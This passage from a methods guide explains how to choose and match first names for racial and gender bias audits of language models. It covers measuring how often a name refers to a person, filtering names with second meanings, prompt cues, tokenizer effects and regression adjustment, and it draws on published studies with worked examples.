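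Such errors could matter a lot, because the choice of frequencies changed the study's main result. With the 5.5-to-1 names, the models favored white names in 85.1 percent of the tests. When the white names were about as frequent as the Black ones, the models favored Black names in 51.9 percent of the tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The two versions also used mostly different white names, so frequency may not be the only cause. The name May is only one of 20 white women's names in the main test, and a single bad match wouldn't reverse the result.

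### Earlier versions of the share

Zhong, Cambria and Rajapakse (2018), in *Named Entity Analysis and Extraction with Uncommon Words*, used a similar share to study what distinguishes names from ordinary text. They worked with two collections in which people had already marked the names, and calculated for each word:

share = uses inside a name / all uses

In a collection of news articles, they required a share of 1. In the other collection they accepted 0.95, because the annotators had not marked some words that should have counted as names, such as "American". They took 0.95 from the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

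Their share includes names of every kind, so "Charlotte" would score close to 1 because its uses for people and for the city both count. For a first-name audit, only the uses for people belong in the numerator. The collections are also small, at about 300,000 and 2 million words, so a name like Lakisha might not occur in them at all.

To find people whom a language model was unlikely to know, *Critical Confabulation* (2025) ran a recognizer on one set of documents. It kept the names that occurred fewer than 51 times and in at least three documents, and then counted those strings in another corpus. Because the two counts come from different texts, dividing one by the other would not give a person share.

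### Filtering names by their embeddings

Some studies have removed ambiguous names by using older word embeddings instead of counting people. These embeddings mix all of a spelling's meanings together, so if a string is mostly a person's name, its embedding should resemble those of other names.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, applied this idea to names that both women and men have. They tested whether a name's embedding reflects the share of its bearers who are women, but names such as "Will" that are also ordinary words interfered with the test. To remove such names, they averaged the embeddings of all the names, measured each name's distance from that average, and dropped the 20 percent farthest away. For the 50 names in their final list, the correlation between the embedding's gender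 association and the share of women was 0.84.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, refined the filter. They were searching for biases automatically, by grouping names and finding the words closest to each group. Names such as May and Virginia would have added words about months and states. The filter had four steps:

1. Take all first names that at least 1,000 American babies received from 1938 to 2017, and keep those that have an embedding.
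2. Draw the same number of other words at random from the 50,000 most frequent words in the embedding.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the names from the other words. The classifier finds the direction in which the two groups differ most clearly.
4. Score each name by how far it lies in the direction of the names, and drop the 20 percent with the lowest scores.

For an embedding trained on Google News, this left about 6,300 names, so the filter must have removed about 1,600.

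A plot in the same paper comes closer to comparing two counts. It shows each surname's frequency in the American census against its rank in the embedding's vocabulary, which lists frequent strings first. Most surnames follow a clear pattern in which more common surnames rank higher. The names that the classifier removed tend to break this pattern, and Swinger and colleagues note that these are typically words used more often in other ways than as surnames. They used the plot to illustrate the result, not to decide which names to remove.

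A researcher could turn the plot into a quick screen by comparing each name's registry frequency with its string count, which requires no recognizer. But a name can have a high string count for its registry frequency without being ambiguous. Writers may mention one famous bearer constantly, or the name may be common in other countries. Mohammad, for example, would probably look ambiguous in a comparison with an American registry because many of the people mentioned by that name live elsewhere.

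The embedding filter is also easy to apply, and some evidence supports the idea behind it. Pham and colleagues found that the embeddings of popular American first names form a distinct cluster, while those of places, organizations and other things are more spread out. But always removing 20 percent is a crude rule. Of the 300 names that An and colleagues used in their hiring study, 31 are also familiar English words or large places. A 20 percent cut would remove 60 names, including at least 29 that are neither.

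The filter may also remove unusual names that aren't ambiguous. The names in Swinger and colleagues' study still formed clusters by gender, race and age after filtering. A name from a small group could therefore lie far from the average simply because most names on the list belong to other groups. Anyone using this method should check which groups lose the most names.

Newer embedding models take context into account, which makes the method harder to apply to them. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) put each candidate name into three templates, averaged the embeddings and compared the result with phrases describing each racial or ethnic group. It then ranked the names by how distinctive they were of one group. This helps find names with a strong demographic association, but it probably wouldn't reveal that April is also a month, because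 a template that presents April as a name excludes the other meaning.

### Choosing the cut-offs

There is no theoretically correct cut-off for the person share. A value of 0.4 is no better founded than the 0.95 that Zhong and colleagues used or the 20 percent that Swinger and colleagues removed. It is sensible to choose a value before running the audit, because a researcher who chooses afterward could pick the one that gives the most striking gap. The sorting can then be repeated with other values, such as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. If only a few names change category, the choice of cut-off matters little.

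A name should be labelled "unclear" if the interval for its share includes the cut-off. The researcher can then read more sentences or leave the name out. The interval should account for uncertainty in precision and recall as well as sampling error.

Using uncorrected shares would also treat women's and men's names differently. Mehrabi and colleagues found that recognizers miss a larger share of women's names than of men's. Suppose a woman's name and a man's name each refer to a person in half of their uses, but the recognizer finds 70 percent of those uses for the woman's name and 90 percent for the man's. If it never labels other uses as people, the measured shares are 0.35 and 0.45. A cut-off of 0.4 would then remove only the woman's name.

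An invented name can help identify such problems. Mishra and colleagues put the string "Syedtiastephen" into the same sentences as their real names. The recognizer built on ELMo labeled it as a person 93 percent of the time, but labeled Salma as a person only 51 percent of the time and as a place 36 percent. When a real name does worse than a meaningless string, the recognizer has probably learned something that leads it away from the right label, perhaps a second meaning or a bias against names from that group. The name then needs to be checked by hand. The comparison only works with a recognizer that usually recognizes the invented string as a name, and the large spaCy model did so just 30 percent of the time.

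McCoy and colleagues' study of birthdays offers a precedent for setting a cut-off on the person count. When its counts are converted to rates, the top band begins at roughly 560 mentions per billion words, and the lowest ends at about 5. A cut-off for first names could probably be lower, since learning a name's usual gender takes less evidence than learning one person's birthday.

Registry minimums can't replace a person count, because they measure how many people have a name, not how often the name is mentioned. An and Rudinger required at least 200 voters with a name, and Swinger and colleagues required 1,000 births. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a recent study of AI-written résumé summaries, relies on the registry minimum that Nghiem and colleagues used for their list of 320 names.

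A cut-off can also exclude most names but few people. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a hundred years of Israeli registry data, in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91 percent of the population but less than 3 percent of distinct names. A researcher who sorts an entire registry will therefore find most of its names rare or unknown, even if most people have a usable one. It helps to report how many names are in each category and how many people have them.

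### Testing whether a name is really unknown

A very low person count suggests that the model knows nothing about a name, but it isn't proof. The model may have read text that the corpus lacks, or it may infer gender or origin from the spelling. A recognition probe tests this by asking the model about the name and comparing its answers with those for invented names:

1. Sort the real names into bands by person count, such as 1 to 9, 10 to 99 and 100 to 999.
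2. For each real name, invent one with a similar length and the same ending. Search the corpus to confirm that it doesn't occur.
3. Ask the model whether each name is usually a woman's or a man's, or what part of the world it comes from. Use several wordings and vary the order of the options.
4. In each band, calculate how often the model gives the registry's answer for the real name, and how often it gives that same answer for the invented counterpart.

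An invented name has no right answer, but the responses to it show how much the model can guess from spelling. Suppose the model correctly identifies the gender of 88 percent of the real names in the lowest band, and gives the same answer for 85 percent of their counterparts. Spelling could then explain almost all of its success. If the figures in a higher band are 97 and 84 percent, the model has probably learned many of those names individually. The cut-off for unknown names belongs where the two figures start to diverge. (These percentages are invented.)

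The probe works better for a whole band than for a single name. With 100 names in a band, each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a difference between 88% and 85% could easily be due to chance. Asking about the same name 50 times doesn't solve this, because it shows only how consistently the model answers for that name.

The invented names are needed because a model can accurately guess race from names it has hardly ever seen. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared language models with BISG, a standard method that infers race from a person's surname and place of residence. The study used records from Florida and North Carolina and sorted the surnames by their frequency in the 2010 census list. The models' advantage over BISG was largest for surnames that weren't on the list, and Gemini 3.0 Flash classified these as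 accurately as the others. If the models relied on memory, their advantage should have been smallest for the rarest surnames. First names may behave differently, but the result is a strong reason not to treat a correct guess as proof that a model has learned that name.

An unknown name can still carry a demographic association. If the model associates the name's spelling with Black women, the name may work in an audit even though its person count is near zero. The audit would then measure how the model responds to a type of spelling, which is not quite the same as how it responds to a familiar name.

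Wrong or missing answers are also hard to interpret. Tonneau and colleagues found that models often failed to identify the race associated with a name when "unknown" was an allowed answer. Running the probe both with and without that option helps to show whether a model lacks the association or has it but doesn't output it. With an open model, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "she" and "he" after a neutral sentence containing the name instead of asking the model directly.

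Gautam and colleagues point out that many Chinese names don't indicate gender once written in the Latin alphabet, and that Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy but girls' names in Germany. The probe should therefore specify a country, and for some names it should test only for origin.

A good result on the probe doesn't show that a name is unambiguous, because the question identifies April, for example, as a first name rather than a month.

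### What the comparison misses

A name with one very famous bearer can have a high person count and a high person share. Donald would pass both tests, even though, as Shwartz and colleagues stress, writers don't discuss all Donalds equally often. A third number can identify such names:

concentration = uses of the most common full name / uses of all full names that begin with the first name

The most common full name for Donald is presumably "Donald Trump". The measure misses sentences that call Trump only "Donald", but it should be good enough to flag the name.

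A famous person can also hide a name's ambiguity when the researcher uses full names to estimate how often the name refers to a person. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, "Williams" follows "Grant" more than twice as often per use as it follows "Sarah", although "Grant" is also an ordinary word and a surname. This is probably because of the basketball player Grant Williams.

Surnames cause a similar error. Counting only labels that begin with "Jackson" still includes sentences such as "Jackson said", where a newspaper is probably using a surname. For such names, counting only uses followed by another name is safer.

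The counts can miss a name's meanings in other languages. Luz is the Spanish word for "light", but in an English corpus the string may nearly always refer to a woman or form part of a longer name. Its person share would then be high, even though a multilingual model has also been trained on a great deal of Spanish text containing the word. A second count in a Spanish corpus would reveal the ambiguity, provided the recognizer was trained on Spanish. The researcher should choose languages based on the origins of the names on the list, because otherwise the rule will find the ambiguous English names and miss the others.

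The share measures how often the other meaning occurs, but not how strongly it affects the output. Coral and Austin could have the same share and still affect a salary estimate differently, because Austin is also a city and pay differs between cities.

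## Removing ambiguous names or making the context settle the reading

Before running the model, a researcher can either remove names known to be ambiguous or keep them and word the prompt so that a name like April can only refer to a person. Removal prevents both misreading and leakage from the other meaning, but it changes which people the audit is about. Adding context keeps those people in the audit and helps prevent misreading, but it does much less to prevent leakage. For example, the model still gave Ocean's friend a houseboat after the words "His name is".

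### Ways to remove ambiguous names

The quickest filter removes any name that appears in a dictionary or a list of places. Its results depend heavily on how long those lists are. A short dictionary removes April and Hope, while a large one also removes Frank, Jack and John. A complete list of the world's places would remove even Emily, the name of a small city in Minnesota, so the list should include only places above a minimum population.

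Matching spellings also ignores how often each meaning occurs. This problem affected *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023), which searched two datasets for gendered language, partly by matching words against a dictionary of names. The dictionary lists "Great" as a man's name, and the word occurs 14,330 times in ReDial, a collection of conversations about movies. The study's total for men's names in ReDial is 49,909, so "Great" apparently accounts for 29 percent of it.

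Capitalization offers a simple refinement. To build a list of ordinary words, Swinger and colleagues dropped "john" because "John" is more frequent. An auditor could reverse the rule and drop names that are more frequent in lower case. This would remove Precious and keep John, but it would miss April and Charlotte because the month and the city are also capitalized.

Checking by hand catches meanings that no list contains. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, published a rule of this kind with the number of names it removed. They were developing a method for changing a model's gender associations, and they needed names with only one gender and one meaning. They started with government records from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia:

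| Step | Names removed | Names left |
|---|---|---|
| All names in the records | | 133,910 |
| Drop names with a count below 20,000 | 132,213 | 1,697 |
| Drop names common for both genders | 67 | 1,630 |
| Drop names with another meaning, by hand | 232 | 1,398 |

The last step removed 14 percent of the names that reached it. Drechsel and Herbold ignored capitalization so that the list would also suit models that don't distinguish upper from lower case. They therefore dropped Drew, the past tense of "draw", and Henry, the unit of inductance. Few sentences containing "Henry" are about inductance, so the rule is stricter than most audits need.

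Removing ambiguous names is also hard to do consistently. Drechsel and Herbold removed Florence because it is a city and Mercedes because it is a make of car, but their published list still contains Dallas, Lincoln and Bentley. Two people checking the list independently would probably have caught some of these.

A cut-off for the person share handles Henry better, because it considers how often the other meaning occurs. Its cost is the work of counting and correcting. The filters make different mistakes:

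| Filter | Removes correctly | Tends to miss | May remove needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | April, Hope | Charlotte, Luz | Frank, Henry |
| Place list | Charlotte, Kenya | Hope, Hunter | Emily, if the list includes small towns |
| Hand check | Mercedes | Anything the checker overlooks, such as Dallas | Henry, under a strict rule |
| Person share | April, May | Names with a rare but vivid second meaning | Names the recognizer often fails to label as people |

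It makes sense to combine these methods. A researcher can use a dictionary and a list of place names to find potentially ambiguous names, then estimate how often each of those names refers to a person. People can then check the names close to the cut-off.

### What removal costs

The names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reprint, show how unevenly a filter can fall. There are nine names in each group. Suppose a researcher removes familiar English words, countries and large cities:

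| Group | Names removed | Names left |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | Ebony, Kenya | 7 |
| White men | Jay | 8 |
| Black men | none | 9 |
| White women | none | 9 |

A longer place list would also remove Tyrone, which is a county in Northern Ireland.

The imbalance can go the other way. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also reprint 100 names from a well-known psychological test of racial attitudes. The same filter would remove at least six white names from that list (Amber, Chip, Crystal, Frank, Heather and Jack) but only two Black ones (Ebony and Jasmine).

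If the groups have to be the same size, the researcher must then remove more names. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that some Black names on the longer list were too rare in their corpus, they deleted an equal number of white names at random. Doing the same with the résumé names would cut every group to seven, so the audit would lose eight of its 36 names to remove three ambiguous ones.

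The remaining names are also less varied. Without Ebony and Kenya, the Black women's names are Aisha, Keisha, Lakisha, Latonya, Latoya, Tamika and Tanisha. Five of the seven begin with "La" or "Ta". A result based on them is weaker evidence of how the model treats Black women whose names don't fit that pattern.

The names that remain may also be more common, because researchers often set a minimum frequency before checking names by hand. Drechsel and Herbold's minimum removed almost 99 percent of the names in the records. A minimum like this probably removes a larger share of women's names than of men's. Swinger and colleagues note that women's names are more varied, while the most common names more often belong to men. A gap measured with common names may not hold for people with rarer ones.

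Removing ambiguous names can also change the average birth year that a list suggests. Heather and April were most popular in the 1970s and early 1980s, while Hunter and Tanner became fashionable later. Suppose a group has ten names, five typical of women born around 1978, including Heather and April, and five typical of women born around 1998. Removing Heather and April raises the average birth year from 1988 to 1990.5. The shift is small, but age had a stronger effect than race in the test by Bhetwal and colleagues. Replacing each removed name with an unambiguous one from the same years avoids the problem.

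Social class is harder to keep constant. The 2024 study of hiring emails by An, Acquaye and colleagues includes Buddy, Dusty and Rusty among its white men's names. These names probably suggest a different background to many American readers than Matthew or Andrew do. If removing them raised the acceptance rate for white men, the reason could be their class associations as much as their ambiguity.

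The most obvious drawback of removing ambiguous names is that the audit no longer covers people called April or Hunter. They may still be worse off because of their names, even if race and gender aren't the reason. Running the model on a few dozen extra names takes little compute, so a researcher can leave the ambiguous names out of the main comparison and report their results separately.

### Cues that make the name a person

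Keeping the names requires a prompt that leaves no doubt about what they refer to. Every cue that does this also tells the model something else:

| Cue | Example | What else it may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | April Washington | Race, ethnicity and sometimes a place |
| Title | Ms. April | Gender, and with "Mrs." marital status |
| Pronoun | April (she/her) | Gender |
| Occupation | April, a nurse | Gender, education and income |
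| Explicit phrase | a person named April | Little, though it draws attention to the name |
| Form field | First name: April | Little, apart from an official setting |

An extra signal does little harm if it is the same for every group in the comparison. A study of gender can give everyone the same surname, and a study of race can compare women who all have the title "Ms." But the same signal doesn't suit every name equally well. For example, Mohammad Williams looks odder than John Williams.

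When the cue differs between groups, its effect becomes part of the gap. The audit by Salinas and colleagues, with its Washingtons and Beckers, has this problem. A researcher can separate the two effects by combining every first name with every surname. Suppose a model suggests these salaries, in thousands of dollars (the figures are invented):

| | Becker | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 100 | 98 |
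| Lakisha | 97 | 94 |

first-name effect = (100 + 98)/2 − (97 + 94)/2 = 3.5

surname effect = (100 + 97)/2 − (98 + 94)/2 = 2.5

An audit that compared only Emily Becker with Lakisha Washington would show a gap of 6, more than 40% of which comes from the surname. The full design needs twice as many prompts, and some of its name combinations will be unusual.

A pronoun also doesn't always settle whether a name refers to a person or a place. Pham and colleagues used "she" in their texts about people whose names resemble places, such as "I recently visited Italys. She was as charming as always", but GPT-4o and GPT-5 each missed more than a tenth of those names. English speakers sometimes call a country or a city "she". When the researchers put real places into these texts, human respondents classified them as people 71 percent of the time.

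### Names in one experiment, pronouns in the other

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, signaled gender in two ways when they gave language models 120 real résumés from 24 fields. They asked the models whether to hire each candidate, how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, and what total pay to offer.

In the first experiment, the candidate had one of the 25 most popular boys' or girls' names of the 2000s. The researchers chose popular names so that the models would recognize them and their usual gender. In the second, the candidate had one of 25 gender-neutral names, followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The researchers tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024, but used GPT-4 only in the second experiment.

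Across all the models, women were 14.5 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. The models also generally rated women as more qualified, especially when the prompt stated pronouns. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less pay. The largest gap in any single field was 11 cents on the dollar, in Mistral's offers to consultants. With all fields combined, the gap was under 3 cents.

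The results depended on whether the prompt signaled gender with pronouns or names. For Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 model, the pay difference was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. With the basic hiring prompt, Gemini's decisions differed significantly by gender when the prompt stated pronouns (p = 0.006) but not when it relied on names (p = 0.48). GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, with p-values of 0.26 for pronouns and 0.01 for names. The pronoun test apparently also includes the "they/them" candidates, so the p-values aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a researcher who ran only one experiment could have reached a different conclusion about either model depending on which one they ran.

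The pronoun design works much better when names are ambiguous. Its gender-neutral list contains Jordan, Angel and Harley, but each appears equally often with all three sets of pronouns. Any effect of the country Jordan on the model's answers is therefore in all three averages and largely cancels out. The first experiment lacks this protection because Grace, Madison and Victoria are on the women's list, while Christian is the only clearly ambiguous name on the men's.

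The design has its own drawbacks. It measures the response to an explicit statement of gender, and models may be more careful when gender is stated openly. Pronouns on a résumé may also suggest something about a candidate's age or politics. The design has no direct equivalent for race, because people don't normally put their race in brackets after their name.

The "gender-neutral" names are only roughly neutral, because the rule allowed up to three-quarters of a name's bearers to have the same gender. Gerszberg and colleagues also chose these names from births since 1910, which is why the list includes Johnnie, Marion and Ollie. The two experiments therefore differ in the age of the names as well as in the cue, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pronouns.

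### When context changes what the audit measures

Stating an occupation may make clear that Dakota is a person, but An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* that it also changes how feminine or masculine the model's representation of the name is.

They studied four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. First they took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and found the direction in which the embeddings of each pair differ most. Then they measured how far the embedding of a first name points that way:

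gender score = name's embedding · gender direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A higher score means a more feminine representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this score alone predicted a name's usual gender correctly 75 percent of the time, about as often as the whole embedding did. A random direction was correct 47 percent of the time.

Next they placed 470 names in sentences such as "Jody is a nurse", using 28 occupations, and asked the models whether the person was male or female. In all four models, female-dominated occupations made the names more feminine, both in the gender score and in the probability of the answer "female". Male-dominated occupations had the opposite effect. Gender-neutral names shifted most. In every model except OLMo, strongly male or female names mostly kept their gender whatever the occupation.

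Giving every candidate the same occupation therefore doesn't make the effect cancel. Suppose that without an occupation a model gives Emily a 98 percent probability of being female and Dakota 45 percent. Adding "a nurse" raises these to 99 and 75 percent. The difference between the two names falls from 53 points to 24, so an audit would probably find a smaller gender gap even if the model's bias had not changed. (The percentages are invented.)

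A shift inside the model doesn't always carry over to its decisions. The study also had the models guess people's occupations from biographies with the names swapped. For each occupation, it compared how strongly the models' guesses were related to a name's gender score and to its real-world gender. The strengths of these two relationships had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, and they clearly disagreed for some occupations. The gender score is useful for detecting that a cue has changed something inside the model, but it is a poor substitute for checking the output.

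An, Baumler and colleagues used the word "person" in place of an occupation as a neutral comparison. For the same reason, "a person named Dakota" or a plain form field is usually a better cue than a job. If the audit needs an occupation, as most hiring audits do, the researcher can run it with several occupations that differ in how many women hold them. Bhetwal and colleagues likewise found that name bias depends strongly on the sentence, so a single wording is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

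### Testing whether the context worked

A researcher can find out whether a cue settles the reading by asking the model what the name refers to:

1. Choose ambiguous and unambiguous names from the same demographic group, with similar person counts.
2. Put each name into the exact audit prompt, once with the cue and once without it.
3. Replace the audit question with a request to list every person, place, organization and date in the text.
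4. Calculate how often the model lists each kind of name as a person.

Asking for a list is less leading than asking "Is April a person?" The test also has to be run in a separate conversation, since a question about the name could influence the salary offer that follows.

Suppose the results for women's names look like this (again with invented figures):

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
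| Ambiguous names | 84% | 98% |
| Unambiguous names | 97% | 99% |

The difference between names with and without a second meaning shrinks from 13 points to 1, so the cue works. If both percentages had stayed low, that would have meant the prompt itself was unclear. Comparing names within one group matters because a model may recognize one group's names less often than another's for reasons unrelated to a second meaning.

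If the model makes no mistakes in n independent prompts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That is 5 percent for 60 prompts and 1 percent for 300, provided the prompts use different names.

Pham and colleagues define two further requirements worth borrowing. The first is consistency, which means that the model should read a name the same way in similar texts. Every model they tested was consistent at least about 95 percent of the time for popular names, but most were inconsistent for at least a tenth of the unusual names. An audit with several templates should therefore test each template. The second requirement is precision, which the researcher can check by including a few sentences in which "Charlotte" refers to the city.

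Drechsel and Herbold collected 83,772 sentences from novels, each with a name followed by "he" or "she", and inserted 100 different names into each. They kept only the 27,031 in which BERT predicted the right pronoun for every name. This suited their purpose, because they wanted sentences in which the name clearly determines the pronoun. In an audit, the same filter would favor prompts in which the model's gender associations are strongest, which could exaggerate the bias. An auditor should instead select prompts in which the model treats the name as a person's, whether or not it predicts the right gender.

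The researcher can still use the model's guess as a separate check by asking for the gender of each name with and without the cue, as An, Baumler and colleagues did with occupations. If "a person named" leaves the gender probabilities almost unchanged while "a nurse named" moves them by 20 points, the first cue is the safer choice. For a cue that might signal race, such as a surname, the researcher can make the same comparison with a question about race.

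## Matching names, adjusting the statistics and checking the result

Even when every name is unambiguous and the prompt is clear, one group's names may be more common than another's, or the tokenizer may split them more often. A researcher can match the names on these properties before running the model, or adjust for them in the analysis afterward. Both methods account only for measured properties, so the researcher also needs checks that could reveal whether other differences between the names affected the result.

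### Matching names before the audit

Nayeem and Rafiei developed a method called NameTrace to study whether models process single-token names differently from names that the tokenizer splits. They ran 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida voter records, through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 of the names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12.

To compare groups, they used 7,469 names that occur at least 100 times in the records and have a clear demographic association:

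| Group | Names | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

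These differences limit how well an audit can match its groups. A researcher who used only names that all 12 tokenizers keep whole would have about 214 for white men and about 12 for Black women.

Nayeem and Rafiei then built 200 pairs of names. Both names in a pair belong to the same racial and gender group, but one is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while the other takes two or three tokens. To find similar names, they calculated a score for each possible pair:

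matching score = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in racial share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

A lower score means a closer match. The count is the number of people with the name in the records. The racial share is the proportion of those people who belong to the name's main racial group, and the gender share is the proportion who belong to its main gender.

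Suppose 1,200 voters have one name and 900 have the other. The names have five and seven letters, Black shares of 0.90 and 0.84, female shares of 0.99 and 0.97, and different first letters. With natural logarithms, the score for this invented pair is:

0.29 + 0.50 + 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.25 = 1.16

Most of this score comes from spelling. One extra letter adds as much to the score as a 28 percent difference in the number of voters, or a difference of almost 17 percentage points in the racial share. Another study could reasonably choose different weights.

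For each of the eight groups, Nayeem and Rafiei kept the 25 best pairs that had no name in common. They used half the pairs to set up their measurements and the other half to test those measurements.

The matching is careful, but it measures a name's frequency by how many registered voters have it. It doesn't account for how often the string occurs in a corpus or for its person share, and Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the models' training data. Kenya and Keisha could therefore count as a close match if similar numbers of voters have each name, even though the string "Kenya" occurs 52 times as often as "Keisha" in Dolma.

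For a racial comparison, a researcher would pair a Black name with a white name of the same gender and token count. The score should use the person count instead of the number of voters and add a term for the person share. It should also compare how strongly each name is associated with its own group, so that the audit doesn't pair a name that is 95 percent Black with one that is 66 percent white.

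When Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced a name with another from the same group in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, they chose one from the same frequency band in the Pile. Pile counts are closer to what a model has read than a voter file is, but they include every use of a string, such as "May" the month, so the name May could be replaced with one that is far more common as a name.

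### What the matched pairs showed

NameTrace measures what happens inside a model before it answers. Each prompt described a candidate for a fellowship, a job or a loan, or a patient, and ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". At a middle layer of the model, Nayeem and Rafiei calculated the probabilities of a short list of adjectives and combined them:

score = sum of (probability of each adjective × its weight)

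For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For the patient, a higher score means more concern, so "worried" has a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one. The gap is the score of the single-token name minus the score of the split name. The last column applies the same calculation to the model's final output:

| Task | Average gap | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3B | Average gap at the output |
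|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Clinical concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

At the middle layer, all four average gaps are statistically significant, but more than 90% of each comes from Qwen. The gaps in Llama are small, and those in Ministral are close to zero.

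At the output, the gap reverses for hiring and clinical concern, and for the fellowship it is too small to distinguish from zero. Similarly, in a larger test with eight models, 23 of the 32 combinations of model and task favored the single-token name in the middle layers on this scale, while 22 of the 32 favored the split name at the output. An auditor therefore can't assume that splitting a name lowers its bearer's rating.

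Nayeem and Rafiei also changed the models' internal representations of the names directly, which shifted a later choice between two candidates in nearly every pair. The measured direction can therefore influence a decision, but they chose the size of the change, so the natural difference between two names may be too small to do so.

A strong association inside a model may have little effect on its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames. When forced to guess status, Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned high status a probability 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. But when it scored otherwise identical applications, its scores for the two groups were practically the same.

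### Could second meanings explain part of the gap?

A string can get its own token because it is a common word, so single-token names may be ambiguous more often than split ones. If some single-token names are words like Grace or Noble, their favorable meanings could raise the probability of "excellent", and the increase would look like an effect of tokenization.

Nayeem and Rafiei's method of counting single-token names makes this more likely. They tried eight versions of each name, varying the capitalization and whether a space came first. GPT-5's tokenizer keeps 13,575 names whole in at least one version, but only 6,769 when the name is capitalized and follows a space, as it usually would in a sentence. Some of the others may count as single-token names only because the lower-case form is an ordinary word. The percentages by group apparently use this broad count too, because the study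 lists no names that DeepSeek's tokenizer keeps whole when they are capitalized and follow a space.

However, ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the difference between groups. In the list that An, Acquaye and colleagues used for their hiring study, 26 percent of white men's names were familiar English words. Subtracting all 26 points from the 64.8 percent for white men leaves about 39 percent, which is still more than three times the figure for Black women. The two lists differ, so this is only a rough check.

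The gaps inside the models are harder to judge without person counts. A researcher could test the explanation in four steps:

1. Estimate the person count and person share of all 400 names.
2. Leave out every pair in which either name is ambiguous, and recalculate the gaps.
3. Compare ambiguous and unambiguous names that are all single tokens.
4. Fit a regression to the pairs to find the gap that remains when both names have the same counts.

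The regression in the last step is:

gap = a + b × difference in log person count + c × difference in person share

Here a is the remaining gap. If a is still about 0.13 for the fellowship, neither familiarity nor ambiguity explains the gap. If a falls to 0.05, they explain more than half of the gap. The third step can show whether a second meaning matters on its own, because it compares names that the tokenizer handles the same way.

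### Adjusting with a regression

Close matches are often hard to find, and every name without one drops out of the audit. A regression can keep all the names and estimate how much of the gap goes along with differences in their properties:

output = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × log₁₀(person count) + b₃ × person share + b₄ × number of tokens + name effect + error

The group variable is 1 for names in group A and 0 for names in group B, so b₁ is the adjusted gap. Tokens have to be counted with the tokenizer of the model under test. If the audit uses several prompts, the regression also needs a term for the prompt.

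The name effect is a random effect. It lets each name have its own tendency toward higher or lower outputs, beyond what the other terms explain, and treats these tendencies as draws from a common distribution. Without it, the regression would treat 100 answers about Jamal as if they came from 100 different names.

April shows why the person count matters here. Suppose a model adds 0.2 points to a rating for every tenfold increase in person count and reacts to nothing else about a name. In the invented counts used earlier, April refers to a person 60,000 times and Emily 285,000 times, so April's rating is lower:

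0.2 × log₁₀(60,000 / 285,000) ≈ −0.135

An adjustment based on the string counts, 1,000,000 and 300,000, predicts the opposite, that April's rating should be higher:

0.2 × log₁₀(1,000,000 / 300,000) ≈ 0.105

| Count used for the adjustment | Predicted difference, April minus Emily | Difference left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.135 |
| String count | 0.105 | −0.240 |
| Person count | −0.135 | 0 |

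Adjusting with the string count makes the false difference almost twice as large as it would be with no adjustment. In a real audit, the regression also has to estimate the 0.2 from the data. Names like April would usually make that estimate too small, because they look common but are rated like less common names. The adjustment would then be too weak for the other names as well.

The string count isn't useless, because the three numbers are linked:

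log(string count) = log(person count) − log(person share)

Controlling for the logarithms of the string count and the person share therefore gives the same adjusted gap as controlling for the logarithms of the person count and the person share. Using the string count without the person share causes the error.

Common names are much more likely to be single tokens, so a regression on 40 names may not be able to separate the effect of familiarity from that of token count. If almost none of group B's names are as common as group A's, the adjusted gap also depends on assuming that the linear relationship continues where there are no data. With matching, the researcher would notice this lack of overlap because few, if any, names could be paired.

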